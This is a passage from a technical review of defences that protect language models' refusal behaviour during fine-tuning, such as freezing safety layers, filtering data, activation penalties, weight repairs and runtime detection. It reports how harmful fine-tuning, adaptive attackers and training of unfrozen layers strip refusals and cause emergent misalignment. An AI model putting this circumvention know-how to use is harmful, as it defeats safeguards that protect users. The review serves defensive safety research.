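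## Freezing the located layers during fine-tuning

If refusal depends on a band of layers, an obvious protection is to stop fine-tuning from changing that band. Li and colleagues, who located the safety layers by comparing activations and scaling weights, propose this under the name safely partial-parameter fine-tuning. The provider keeps the weights of the safety layers fixed and lets the customer's data update all the others. With plain gradient descent, the update to layer $\ell$ is

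$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell - \eta\, m_\ell\, G_\ell, \qquad m_\ell = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \text{ is a safety layer} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $G_\ell$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. The training signal still passes down through the frozen layers, so the layers below them can learn, and this changes the input that the frozen layers receive.

Li and colleagues consider both a well-meaning person who fine-tunes a downloaded model on harmless data and an attacker who uses a company's fine-tuning service. They assume that the company filters out openly harmful examples and that the attacker doesn't know which layers are the safety layers.

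### Results on data without harmful requests

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three datasets, none of which contained harmful requests. The first had 1,000 ordinary examples. The second had 4,000 harmless questions whose answers all began with "Sure, the answer is". The third had 3,000 examples, half of them ordinary and half with a trigger phrase in the question and the same opening in the answer. They then measured the share of 520 malicious requests that each model answered. The table shows the increase in that share, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

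| Training data | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Scattered safety neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.5 | 3.5 | 25.3 |
| Compliant openings | 58.0 | 2.8 | 56.2 |
| Compliant openings with a trigger | 57.7 | 4.2 | 56.3 |

Freezing the safety layers had little effect on performance. On AlpacaEval, a general test of how well a model follows instructions, the scores of the partly frozen and fully fine-tuned versions never differed by more than 0.5 points.

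The protection also depended on which layers were frozen, so it can't come simply from having fewer weights to train. In gemma-2b-it the safety layers are exactly the middle third, so Li and colleagues could freeze six layers at a time. After training on compliant openings, the model answered 6% of malicious requests with the middle six frozen, 58% with the bottom six frozen, 44% with the top six frozen, and 54% with nothing frozen. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing the 19 layers above the safety layers left the rate at 34%, while freezing the seven safety layers brought it down to 6%.

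### Why freezing scattered neurons doesn't help

The neurons in the last column come from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). These "neurons" are individual entries in the weight matrices. Wei, Huang and colleagues scored each entry's importance for safety and for general ability, then selected those that scored high on safety but not on ability. Removing the selected entries, less than 3% of the total in Llama-2-7B-chat, eliminated nearly all refusals. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before the removal.

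These weights are clearly necessary for refusal in the original model, but freezing them gave limited protection, and almost none when fine-tuning used 100 examples. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples while freezing different shares of the weights, starting with the most safety-relevant. With 10 examples, freezing about half of all the weights reduced attack success from 53% to 34%, and freezing two thirds reduced it to 23%. With 100 examples, attack success was 94% whether they froze none of the weights or half, and 89% when they froze two thirds.

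Their explanation is that fine-tuning may create alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the scattered weights may have more to do with understanding language than with safety. A simpler difference is that a fully frozen band of layers still produces the same output for a given input, whereas freezing scattered weights leaves trainable weights in every layer, so no part of the model is certain to keep working as before.

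### Mixing in harmful examples

In one evaluation of their method, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2 and Phi-3-mini on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 50, 100 or 200 malicious ones. Lee and colleagues mistakenly write that Li and colleagues used only backdoor or ordinary instruction data. The table shows the share of malicious requests that the models answered after this training.

| Model | Frozen | 50 harmful examples | 100 | 200 |
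|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Nothing | 26.0% | 53.7% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Safety layers | 7.9% | 25.6% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Nothing | 59.4% | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | Safety layers | 8.1% | 23.3% | 78.8% |

Freezing helped in every case, but the protection was already weakening. In Llama-2, the frozen model was about as unsafe after 100 harmful examples as the unfrozen model was after 50, so freezing roughly doubled the number needed to do the same damage. The gain was somewhat larger in Phi-3-mini.

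They also used DPO to train the models to prefer harmful responses. With the safety layers frozen, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 10.8% of malicious requests instead of 41.6%, and the share fell by more than half in the other three models. Lee and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so there is no independent check on this result.

### The retest on six models

Lee and colleagues froze more of the network than Li and colleagues had. In each of their six models, they froze every layer from the first to about the transition depth, where restoring the original activations brings refusals back. They then repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples and no harmless ones, training LoRA adapters only on the layers above.

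In Llama-3.1-8B this meant freezing 18 of 32 layers, which might weaken an attack just by leaving fewer weights to train. So they ran a control that froze the same number of layers, counting down from the top. If the choice of layers matters, freezing the located ones should protect the model better than the control does. The table shows the refusal rate with the located layers frozen, then the share of responses that Llama Guard rated unsafe under each condition.

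| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, same number frozen at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
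| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The original models refused at least 91% of these requests, so freezing preserved practically no explicit refusals. But Llama Guard rated the frozen models' responses less harmful in all six cases, and the control had almost no such effect in most of them. The difference was small in Llama and large in OLMo-2-13B.

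The gap between the two scores comes from unhelpful responses without a refusal phrase, which made up 30% of responses with the located layers frozen, compared with 7% after the unrestricted attack. Two thirds of these unhelpful responses included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, Llama with the layers frozen repeated the request and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical". Judged by whether the model gives usable help, freezing gave some protection, although between a quarter and nine tenths of responses were still unsafe.

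LoRA isn't the reason for the failure. When Lee and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights above layer 17 instead, refusal was again 0–1%. The model also fitted the harmful examples equally well, with a final training loss of 0.14–0.16, compared with 0.13–0.17 when nothing was frozen.

### The published safety layers under the same attack

Lee and colleagues also froze the exact bands that Li and colleagues published, in the same four models, and trained all other weights except the embeddings and the unembedding matrix. As a control, they froze an equally wide band higher in the network. The table shows refusal rates after training on 100 harmful examples; before this attack, the rates were between 93% and 100%.

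| Model | Safety layers | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Higher band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Gemma was the only model that kept slightly more refusal with the safety layers frozen than with nothing frozen, and in one of its three runs, the control preserved more refusal than freezing the safety layers did.

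These results look much worse than Li and colleagues' own test with 100 harmful examples, in which the frozen Phi-3-mini answered only 23% of malicious requests. But that test was a milder attack, with ten ordinary examples for every harmful one and half the learning rate. Even with nothing frozen, Llama-2 answered only 54% of the requests after that attack, whereas in the retest it refused at most 13%. Freezing seems to weaken harmful training without stopping it, so whether it appears to work depends on how strong the attack is.

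The kind of data probably matters too. With harmless data, any loss of refusal is only a side effect. Harmful examples give every trainable layer a gradient toward compliance, so if one band is frozen, training can still remove refusal by changing the others.

Lee and colleagues describe an attacker who knows which layers are frozen, but the attack in this test doesn't use that knowledge. It is ordinary fine-tuning on the layers that remain trainable, as any customer of the service would run. Li and colleagues' assumption that the attacker doesn't know which layers are the safety layers therefore gives no protection. Their assumption that the provider filters out harmful examples matters much more.

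### Where the damage went

To see how the attack succeeded, Lee and colleagues froze different numbers of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and measured the transition depth after each attack. Each row of the table covers three training runs.

| Layers frozen | Transition depth |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

Some of this shift is unavoidable. When layers 0–17 are the same in both models, patching them does nothing, so whenever the attack succeeds, the transition must lie above layer 17. It could still have been at layer 18 or 21, but patching had almost no effect up to layer 24.

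After a patch at layer 24, only layers 25–31 are fine-tuned, and the model still complied with harmful requests, so the changes in those seven layers were enough by themselves to remove refusal. The changes that the unrestricted attack made to the same layers were not enough, since even a hybrid that kept the original layers only up to layer 15 mostly refused. With the lower layers frozen, the trainable layers changed more. The average change per trainable matrix was up to 1.57 times as large as in the unrestricted attack, although the total change across the model was smaller.

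Patching in the other direction gave a consistent result. Inserting the attacked model's states into the original Llama at layer 28 eliminated refusal, while inserting states from a harmlessly fine-tuned Llama left most refusals in place. Lee and colleagues didn't test any layers between 12 and 28 this way, so the damaged state might already remove refusal at one of those layers.

The attack bypassed the frozen layers in all six models, but only Llama showed a jump of ten layers or more. The new transition was two layers above the frozen ones in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three above in OLMo-2-13B, four in Yi, and four to nine in Qwen. In one of the three OLMo-2-7B runs, the transition was already at that layer without freezing.

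In the most surprising experiment, Lee and colleagues froze everything except the bottom four layers, so every layer that Li and colleagues' method would select stayed unchanged. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusal was at most 32% in all six models, and at least half of the responses were unsafe. In Llama, refusal was at most 3%, and 90–94% of responses were unsafe.

Changing the earliest layers alters the state that reaches the safety layers, and this was enough to stop refusals, although Li and colleagues treated those early layers as unrelated to recognising malicious requests. All four published bands start at layer 6 or higher, so freezing them does not prevent this attack. Extending the freeze down to layer 0 does, but the attack can then use the layers above the frozen ones.

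Training only the top four layers removed most refusals in five of the six models, but the responses were often harmless. Llama Guard rated at most 28% of the responses from Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen unsafe. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, still refused 57–69% of requests. With only its final layer trainable, it refused 90–96% and gave no unsafe responses, but few customers would pay for such restricted fine-tuning.

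### Locating a behaviour and changing it

Research on factual knowledge had already found that a behaviour can be traced to one place in a model and changed at another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a method called causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, stores a fact.

GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces that probability to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs and measure the share of the lost probability that returns, called the tracing effect. Engineers have used such results to choose which layer to edit when replacing one fact with another.

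Hase and colleagues tested whether this helps. They edited each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew at several layers, using ROME, a method that makes a small change to a single MLP matrix. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

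ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest. The result therefore shows mainly that edits work at nearly every layer, rather than that a particular layer works better. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to another layer can then override the stored information before it reaches the output.

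Tracing a fact doesn't show which other weights could override it, and patching one damaged model likewise doesn't show which other weights could have caused the damage to refusal. Someone editing a fact can use any one of the many layers that work, but someone defending refusal by freezing has to block every layer where training could remove it. The experiments with four trainable layers suggest that such layers exist at both ends of the network.

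The parallel has limits, since Hase and colleagues worked with short factual prompts and warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Editing one fact is also far more targeted than fine-tuning on 100 harmful conversations.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a recent paper, tries to use relocation as a defence. It freezes the safety neurons it finds and gradually removes them, most important first, while fine-tuning the model for safety. This pushes new safety neurons to form elsewhere in the model, so that safety depends less on the original set. The paper reports that attacks which remove a small set of neurons become ineffective. Harmful fine-tuning is a different threat, because it can change all the weights at once.

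### The range in which freezing works

Freezing helps when there are few harmful examples. Some models lose refusal more easily than others, so the number at which freezing stops helping differs between models. Lee and colleagues therefore compared each model at a small number of harmful examples that was enough to make it lose refusal with nothing frozen. The table shows refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen at the top |
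|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the located layers preserved nearly all refusals and did far better than the control, so the location matters at this dose. Tulu and Qwen kept only some of their refusals. In Yi, the control worked almost as well, perhaps because both conditions froze 40 of 48 layers and so had 32 in common. OLMo-2-13B is missing because neither 5 nor 10 examples broke its refusals in these runs.

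Llama's protection still held at ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. Five were enough to break the unprotected model, so freezing at least doubled the number needed, similar to the gain in Li and colleagues' test on Llama-2.

A provider is more likely to see harmful examples mixed into a legitimate dataset. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning Llama on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful.

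| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

The model with frozen layers still learned the legitimate task. When 5% of the training data was harmful, its average loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 with no layers frozen.

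Every mixture had 100 examples, so a higher harmful share also meant more harmful examples, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The distinction matters in practice because a customer's dataset of 10,000 examples with a 5% harmful share would contain 500 harmful ones, far more than Llama withstood when it was trained on harmful examples alone. Li and colleagues' Llama-2 with frozen layers answered only 7.9% of malicious requests after fine-tuning on 1,050 examples, 50 of them harmful. This suggests that ordinary examples dilute the effect, but they used a different model and learning rate.

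Freezing therefore suits a provider who already filters uploaded data and wants protection against the few harmful examples that get through. A customer could still remove Llama's refusals by getting 25 harmful examples past the filter in a dataset that contains little else.

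## Penalties, filters and repairs aimed at chosen layers

Freezing stops a layer's weights from changing. Other defences leave the weights trainable and interfere less. A provider can remove some training examples beforehand, penalise certain activation changes during training, undo part of the weight update afterwards, or check activations while the finished model runs. Most of these methods also target a chosen layer or band of layers. To show that the choice matters, an experiment has to apply the same method at the same strength to other layers and get a worse result.

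### Filtering the training data by one layer

Some harmless training examples weaken refusal more than others. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), Li, Li and colleagues (2025) try to find these examples from the activations they produce at a single layer and remove them before fine-tuning.

They choose the layer with much the same weight-scaling test that Li, Yao and colleagues used to find the safety layers. They multiply the weights of one layer by $1+\alpha$ and then by $1-\alpha$, and each time count how many of 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refuses. With $c_\ell^+$ and $c_\ell^-$ as the two counts, the sensitivity of layer $\ell$ is

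$$k_\ell = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_\ell^+(\alpha) - c_\ell^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

The most sensitive layer was 13 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

LARF's search started at layer 11, on the grounds that earlier layers encode no information about safety. But the published safety layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct are 6 to 12, so the search skipped most of that band and then chose a layer just above it. In Phi-3-mini, LARF selects layer 21, but the published band is 11 to 15. The disagreement may arise partly because one test scales single layers and the other scales bands, but it is still a reason not to treat either result as exact.

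The next step is to score the training examples. The team took 100 harmful instructions and paired each with a refusal and with a harmful answer. Averaging the final-token states at the chosen layer gives a safe reference $r_{\text{safe}}$ and an unsafe one $r_{\text{unsafe}}$. A training example with state $r$ then gets the score

$$\text{score}(r) = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

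The scores identify damaging data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised attack success on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39.0%. The rate was 18.5% with random examples and 0% with the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. When the selection was repeated in Llama-3 using each layer from 11 to 31, the examples chosen at layer 13 did the most damage on all three sets of harmful requests. This is direct evidence that the choice of layer affects how well the scores identify damaging examples.

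Removing the examples helped much less. For each of three ordinary tasks, the team took 10,000 examples and removed either the 2,000 with the highest scores or 2,000 at random. The table shows the share of responses to DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, to which GPT-4o gave the worst possible rating, first after random removal and then after LARF.

| Training task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
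|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 28.0% → 22.0% | 14.5% → 10.25% | 37.5% → 31.5% |
| Medical questions | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.0% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.5% |
| Mathematics | 18.75% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 14.5% | 26.25% → 25.5% |

The average improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and in five of the nine cases it was less than one point. Filtering had similar effects on larger models trained on the medical questions, improving Llama-3-70B by 0.75 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 0.5 and Qwen2.5-72B by 6.

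The first experiment trained only on the worst examples, while the second removed them and trained on the other 8,000. If most examples do a little damage, removing the worst fifth won't prevent much of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering alone can't fully protect a model and suggest combining it with safer training methods.

It also isn't clear how much of the score concerns safety. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples for Llama-3.1, 87.2% had list-style answers, compared with 27.6% of the whole dataset, and the answers were about two and a half times as long as average. Refusals are usually short and harmful instructions long, so the two reference sets probably differ in length and format as well as in safety. A filter that removed the longest list-style answers would be a useful control. LARF is faster than three competing methods. It scored Alpaca in half an hour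 on one GPU, while they took three to six hours.

### Penalising movement along a safety direction

Fine-tuning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems can weaken refusal even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed this in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B after LoRA training on 10,000 problems with long written-out reasoning. But training on the same kind of data slightly or substantially reduced harmful answers in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen2.5-14B.

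Their defence penalises movement along one direction per layer. They took 520 harmful requests and recorded the original model's last-token state after a fixed refusal and after a compliant reply. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction $\hat S_\ell$. During fine-tuning they measure how far the state has moved along it and add the squared distance to the ordinary training loss:

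$$d_\ell = (h'_\ell - h_\ell)\cdot \hat S_\ell, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of penalised layers and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The team computes $d_\ell$ by running each reasoning example with and without the LoRA adapters, so training needs no harmful requests. The penalty doesn't apply to movement at right angles to $\hat S_\ell$, so the model can still learn in most directions. However, the refusal is always the same sentence, so $\hat S_\ell$ may partly encode that wording.

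To choose $M$, the team compared how much fine-tuning changed each layer on harmful and on harmless inputs:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmful})}{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmless})}$$

In the 28-layer 7B model, the ratio was 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 and below 1 from layer 21 upward. In the 36-layer 3B model, it was 1.45 to 2.27 in layers 20 to 26. This comparison is better than looking for the largest change because it partly cancels the tendency of upper layers to change more.

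However, the ratio alone doesn't single out these layers. In the 7B model, layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 had ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, about the same as layer 15. Zhu and colleagues set the lower layers aside because they change little overall, but on harmful inputs layer 10 changed more than half as much as layer 15. CKA also ignores any shift that is the same for every input, so it would miss a uniform shift along the safety direction, which the penalty should prevent.

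The table shows the results for different choices of layers. "Harmful answers" is the share of responses to the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI that GPT-4o mini judged to fulfil the request. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Before fine-tuning | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% |
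| 7B | None | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% | 29.9% |
| 3B | Before fine-tuning | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% |
| 3B | None | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% | 26.8% |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% |

In the 7B model, penalising the five selected layers brought harmful answers back to about the original level, but penalising four more layers lost over half of that improvement. In the 3B model, penalising the selected layers, 20 to 26, wasn't enough. It reduced movement in those layers to almost zero, but the average movement in the layers above them was still −3.0, compared with −2.8 without a penalty. The team then penalised layers 19 to 32, which all had ratios above 1, and this worked. They left out layer 18 as a boundary layer, although its ratio of 1.31 was higher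 than that of any layer from 27 to 32.

In this run the movement mostly stayed where it already was, although they call the failure "displacement compensation", which implies that it shifted to unpenalised layers. There is better evidence of compensation in the run that penalised only layers 20 and 21, where the average size of the movement in the next five layers became 2.8 times as large.

Penalising two layers in the 3B model also left fewer harmful answers than penalising seven, although it badly damaged the SafetyBench score. The drop in harmful answers is hard to reconcile with a simple rule against narrow bands. Each setting used one training seed, so some of these differences may not recur. The team also used the HEx-PHI requests to choose the layers, decide whether to widen the band and report the result, which makes the reported recovery somewhat optimistic. The score on SafetyBench,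 a separate test, also recovered.

The penalty weakened the models' reasoning. Both protected models scored lower on GPQA than they had before fine-tuning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the protected 7B model scored higher than the original (15.0% against 10.4%), but that test has only 30 problems.

Another complication is that the penalty seems to have protected the 7B model mainly by stopping it from adopting the style of reasoning in its training data. After ordinary reasoning training, the model wrote out its thoughts for 60% of the harmful requests, and 39% of those responses were harmful, compared with 4% of the others. With the penalty, it wrote out its thoughts for only 18% of the requests, and 42% of those responses were harmful. If both kinds of response had stayed as harmful as before, this drop alone would have reduced harmful answers from 25% to about 11%, which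 is almost the whole improvement. By contrast, the 3B model with the penalty wrote out its thoughts in every response, but only 10% of the responses were harmful, down from 42%.

Zhu and colleagues also report that prompts whose states moved further from safety became more harmful, with rank correlations of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. But they define movement away from safety as negative and give greater harm a higher score, so a positive correlation would mean the reverse. Either the paper's description of the signs is wrong or this result contradicts its explanation, though the behavioural results don't depend on this correlation.

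### Blocking the features behind emergent misalignment

The safety-direction penalty uses one direction chosen in advance. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead select 20 features from a sparse autoencoder and penalise only changes that move those features in the harmful direction. They aim to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and apply the penalty after layer 20.

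To find the features, they adapted the search that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had used on GPT-4o. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice and, from about 131,000 features, selected the 250 that had increased most and the 250 that had decreased most. They then tested these by steering both the original and the misaligned model, and kept the 20 with the strongest effects.

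Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$ in the original model and $z'_k$ its activity in the model under training, on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that increased with misalignment and $K^-$ those that decreased. The penalty, averaged over the tokens of the training answers, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}(z'_k - z_k)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k - z'_k)^2\right]$$

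ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a feature in $K^+$ had an activity of 2 in the original model and now has 5, it adds 9 to the penalty. If its activity has fallen to 1, it adds nothing. The total training loss is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty.

The training task is itself harmful, so success means that the model still learns to give bad financial advice, for instance, without becoming misaligned on other subjects. With no penalty, 40% of the model's answers to 29 separate test prompts were misaligned. With the penalty at $\lambda = 1{,}000$, this fell to 21% with hardly any loss of coherence. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$ it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

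In the best-known result, an intermediate setting of $\lambda = 13{,}000$ reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, averaged over six training domains, including health advice and insecure code. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by 4.14% in relative terms. The features all came from the model trained on financial advice, so a defender might not need to train a misaligned model for every new domain. The full procedure also worked on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B.

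In controls at layer 20, penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 features that had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, reduced it only partly. Randomly reassigning whether the penalty kept each feature from rising or falling also weakened the effect. These results are good evidence that the selected features contribute to the misbehaviour, and that the penalty doesn't work just by making training harder.

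Ustaomeroglu and Qu obtained even better results with a set of 42 features, but their paper reports them inconsistently. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the appendix text gives a 97% reduction in misalignment and a 40% gain on the narrow tasks, while a figure caption gives 95% and 25%. Both pairs of numbers support the same general conclusion.

### Why the misbehaviour returned

All those results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment returned even under strong penalties. After two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned, close to the 40% after one pass with no penalty. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the model had become misaligned without strengthening the blocked features.

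The layers above 20, which the penalty can't directly affect, may have learned to produce the misbehaviour themselves. To test this, the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the longer training. Misalignment still returned, so changes in the layers up to 20 are enough to cause it.

Freezing the upper layers had looked more useful in the shorter runs, where it allowed a strong penalty to reduce misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its starting level. The upper layers evidently weaken the penalty somewhat when they can adapt, but training can still get around it when they are frozen.

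In a patching experiment, the researchers took the model in which misalignment had returned and, for each token it generated, replaced its state after layer 20 with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell to zero, no answers were incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. The altered upper layers were therefore not enough to cause the misbehaviour when they received original states for the generated tokens. Together with the freezing experiment, this is stronger evidence than patching alone that the cause lies at or below layer 20.

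The sweep across layers gives less evidence about where the damage was. Patching lower layers reduced misalignment more than patching higher ones, but the researchers restored the original states only at prompt positions. A patched prompt state can affect generated tokens only through attention in the layers above the patch, so a higher patch has fewer chances to change the answer. The effect would therefore tend to shrink with depth wherever the damage was. The researchers also call this evidence weak.

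The most likely explanation is that training used other directions in the same layer. Twenty features cover only a small part of a state with 4,096 numbers. When the researchers repeated their search on the newly misaligned model, they found new features at layer 20 that could control misalignment, but only about 60% as effectively as the first set. Blocking 100 features from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during longer training.

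When Lee and colleagues froze Llama's lower layers, the damage could shift only to higher layers. A penalty on a few features, however, leaves all the lower layers trainable, so fine-tuning can get around the penalty without changing the upper layers.

### Repairing the weights after training

A provider can also wait until fine-tuning has finished and then alter the update. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the weights of an aligned model with those of an unaligned one and uses the difference to define a subspace associated with alignment. In layers where the fine-tuning update deviates from that subspace, it projects the update onto it. With $P_\ell$ as the projection for layer $\ell$, the repaired weights are

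$$W_\ell^{\text{repaired}} = W_\ell + P_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell$$

SafeMERGE, which Djuhera and colleagues proposed in 2025, also selects the layers that deviate, but it merges their weights with those of a safer model. Both methods leave the other fine-tuned layers unchanged, so they should preserve more of the customer's intended changes than repairing every layer would.

Projection has a side effect that can make it look more precise than it is. It removes part of the update, so the result is usually smaller, and making any harmful update smaller brings the model closer to the original. A fair control multiplies the whole update by a constant $c$ chosen to give it the same size as the projected one:

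$$c = \frac{\|P_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}$$

Lee and colleagues ran this kind of control on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing a projection in the style of Safe LoRA with plain shrinkage. Projection restored more refusal than shrinkage after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, so the alignment subspace contained useful information. It did no better than shrinkage against two adaptive attackers, who knew about the repairs. The control only tests which directions to keep, so it doesn't show which layers to repair.

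They also tested a simpler repair that uses neither a safer model nor a choice of layers. Any weight update can be written as a sum of separate directions, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$$

The repair deletes the first two terms in every matrix that fine-tuning changed. This could work if learning to comply with harmful requests accounts for most of a short attack's update. In one set of attacks on Llama with 100 harmful examples, the first two of 16 terms made up about 60% of the squared size of the update.

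On four models, after short training of the attention projections only, removing the top two directions of the update restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in every case where the attack had worked. Removing two random directions never restored it above 26%. But Lee and colleagues didn't match the two conditions for how much of the update they removed, so the difference may come partly from the amount removed. If the random directions came from the same 16 as the top two, a random pair would account for an eighth of the update's squared size on average, much less than the top two.

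The repair was also sensitive to ordinary training choices. On Llama, it restored refusal to 99% of the original model's rate after three passes through the data, but to 35% after eight. When the attack trained the MLP weights as well as the attention weights, the repair restored refusal to 74% of that rate. A customer might make either change for reasons unrelated to evading the repair. Against an attacker who knew about the repair and trained around it, removing the top two directions restored no refusals.

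A provider would want to know when the repair has failed. Lee and colleagues tried to predict failure from the relative sizes of the directions in an update. They used 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama to set an alarm threshold that about 5% of such fine-tunes would trigger. The alarm detected only 3 of 14 failures, and 10 of the 11 it missed were ordinary fine-tunes.

Deciding how many directions to remove is harder when the training data mixes harmful and ordinary examples. Removing four restored refusal rates to at least 98% in all nine models trained on such mixtures. The smallest number that worked depended on the share of harmful data, but it could not be inferred from the sizes of the directions.

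Even at that smallest number, the repair removed much of the benefit of the customer's fine-tuning. The models kept 98% of their gain in the probability they gave to held-out reference answers, but only 28% of their gain in ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of a generated answer matches the reference. Repairs can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In one experiment, the model refused 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of harmless ones.

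### Intervening while the model runs

The remaining option is to leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and check each request. HyperSafe uses a fingerprint of the activations across layers to detect harmful prompts and route them to a refusal. This can work even if fine-tuning has destroyed the model's own refusal mechanism, as long as harmful requests are still recognisable from the activations.

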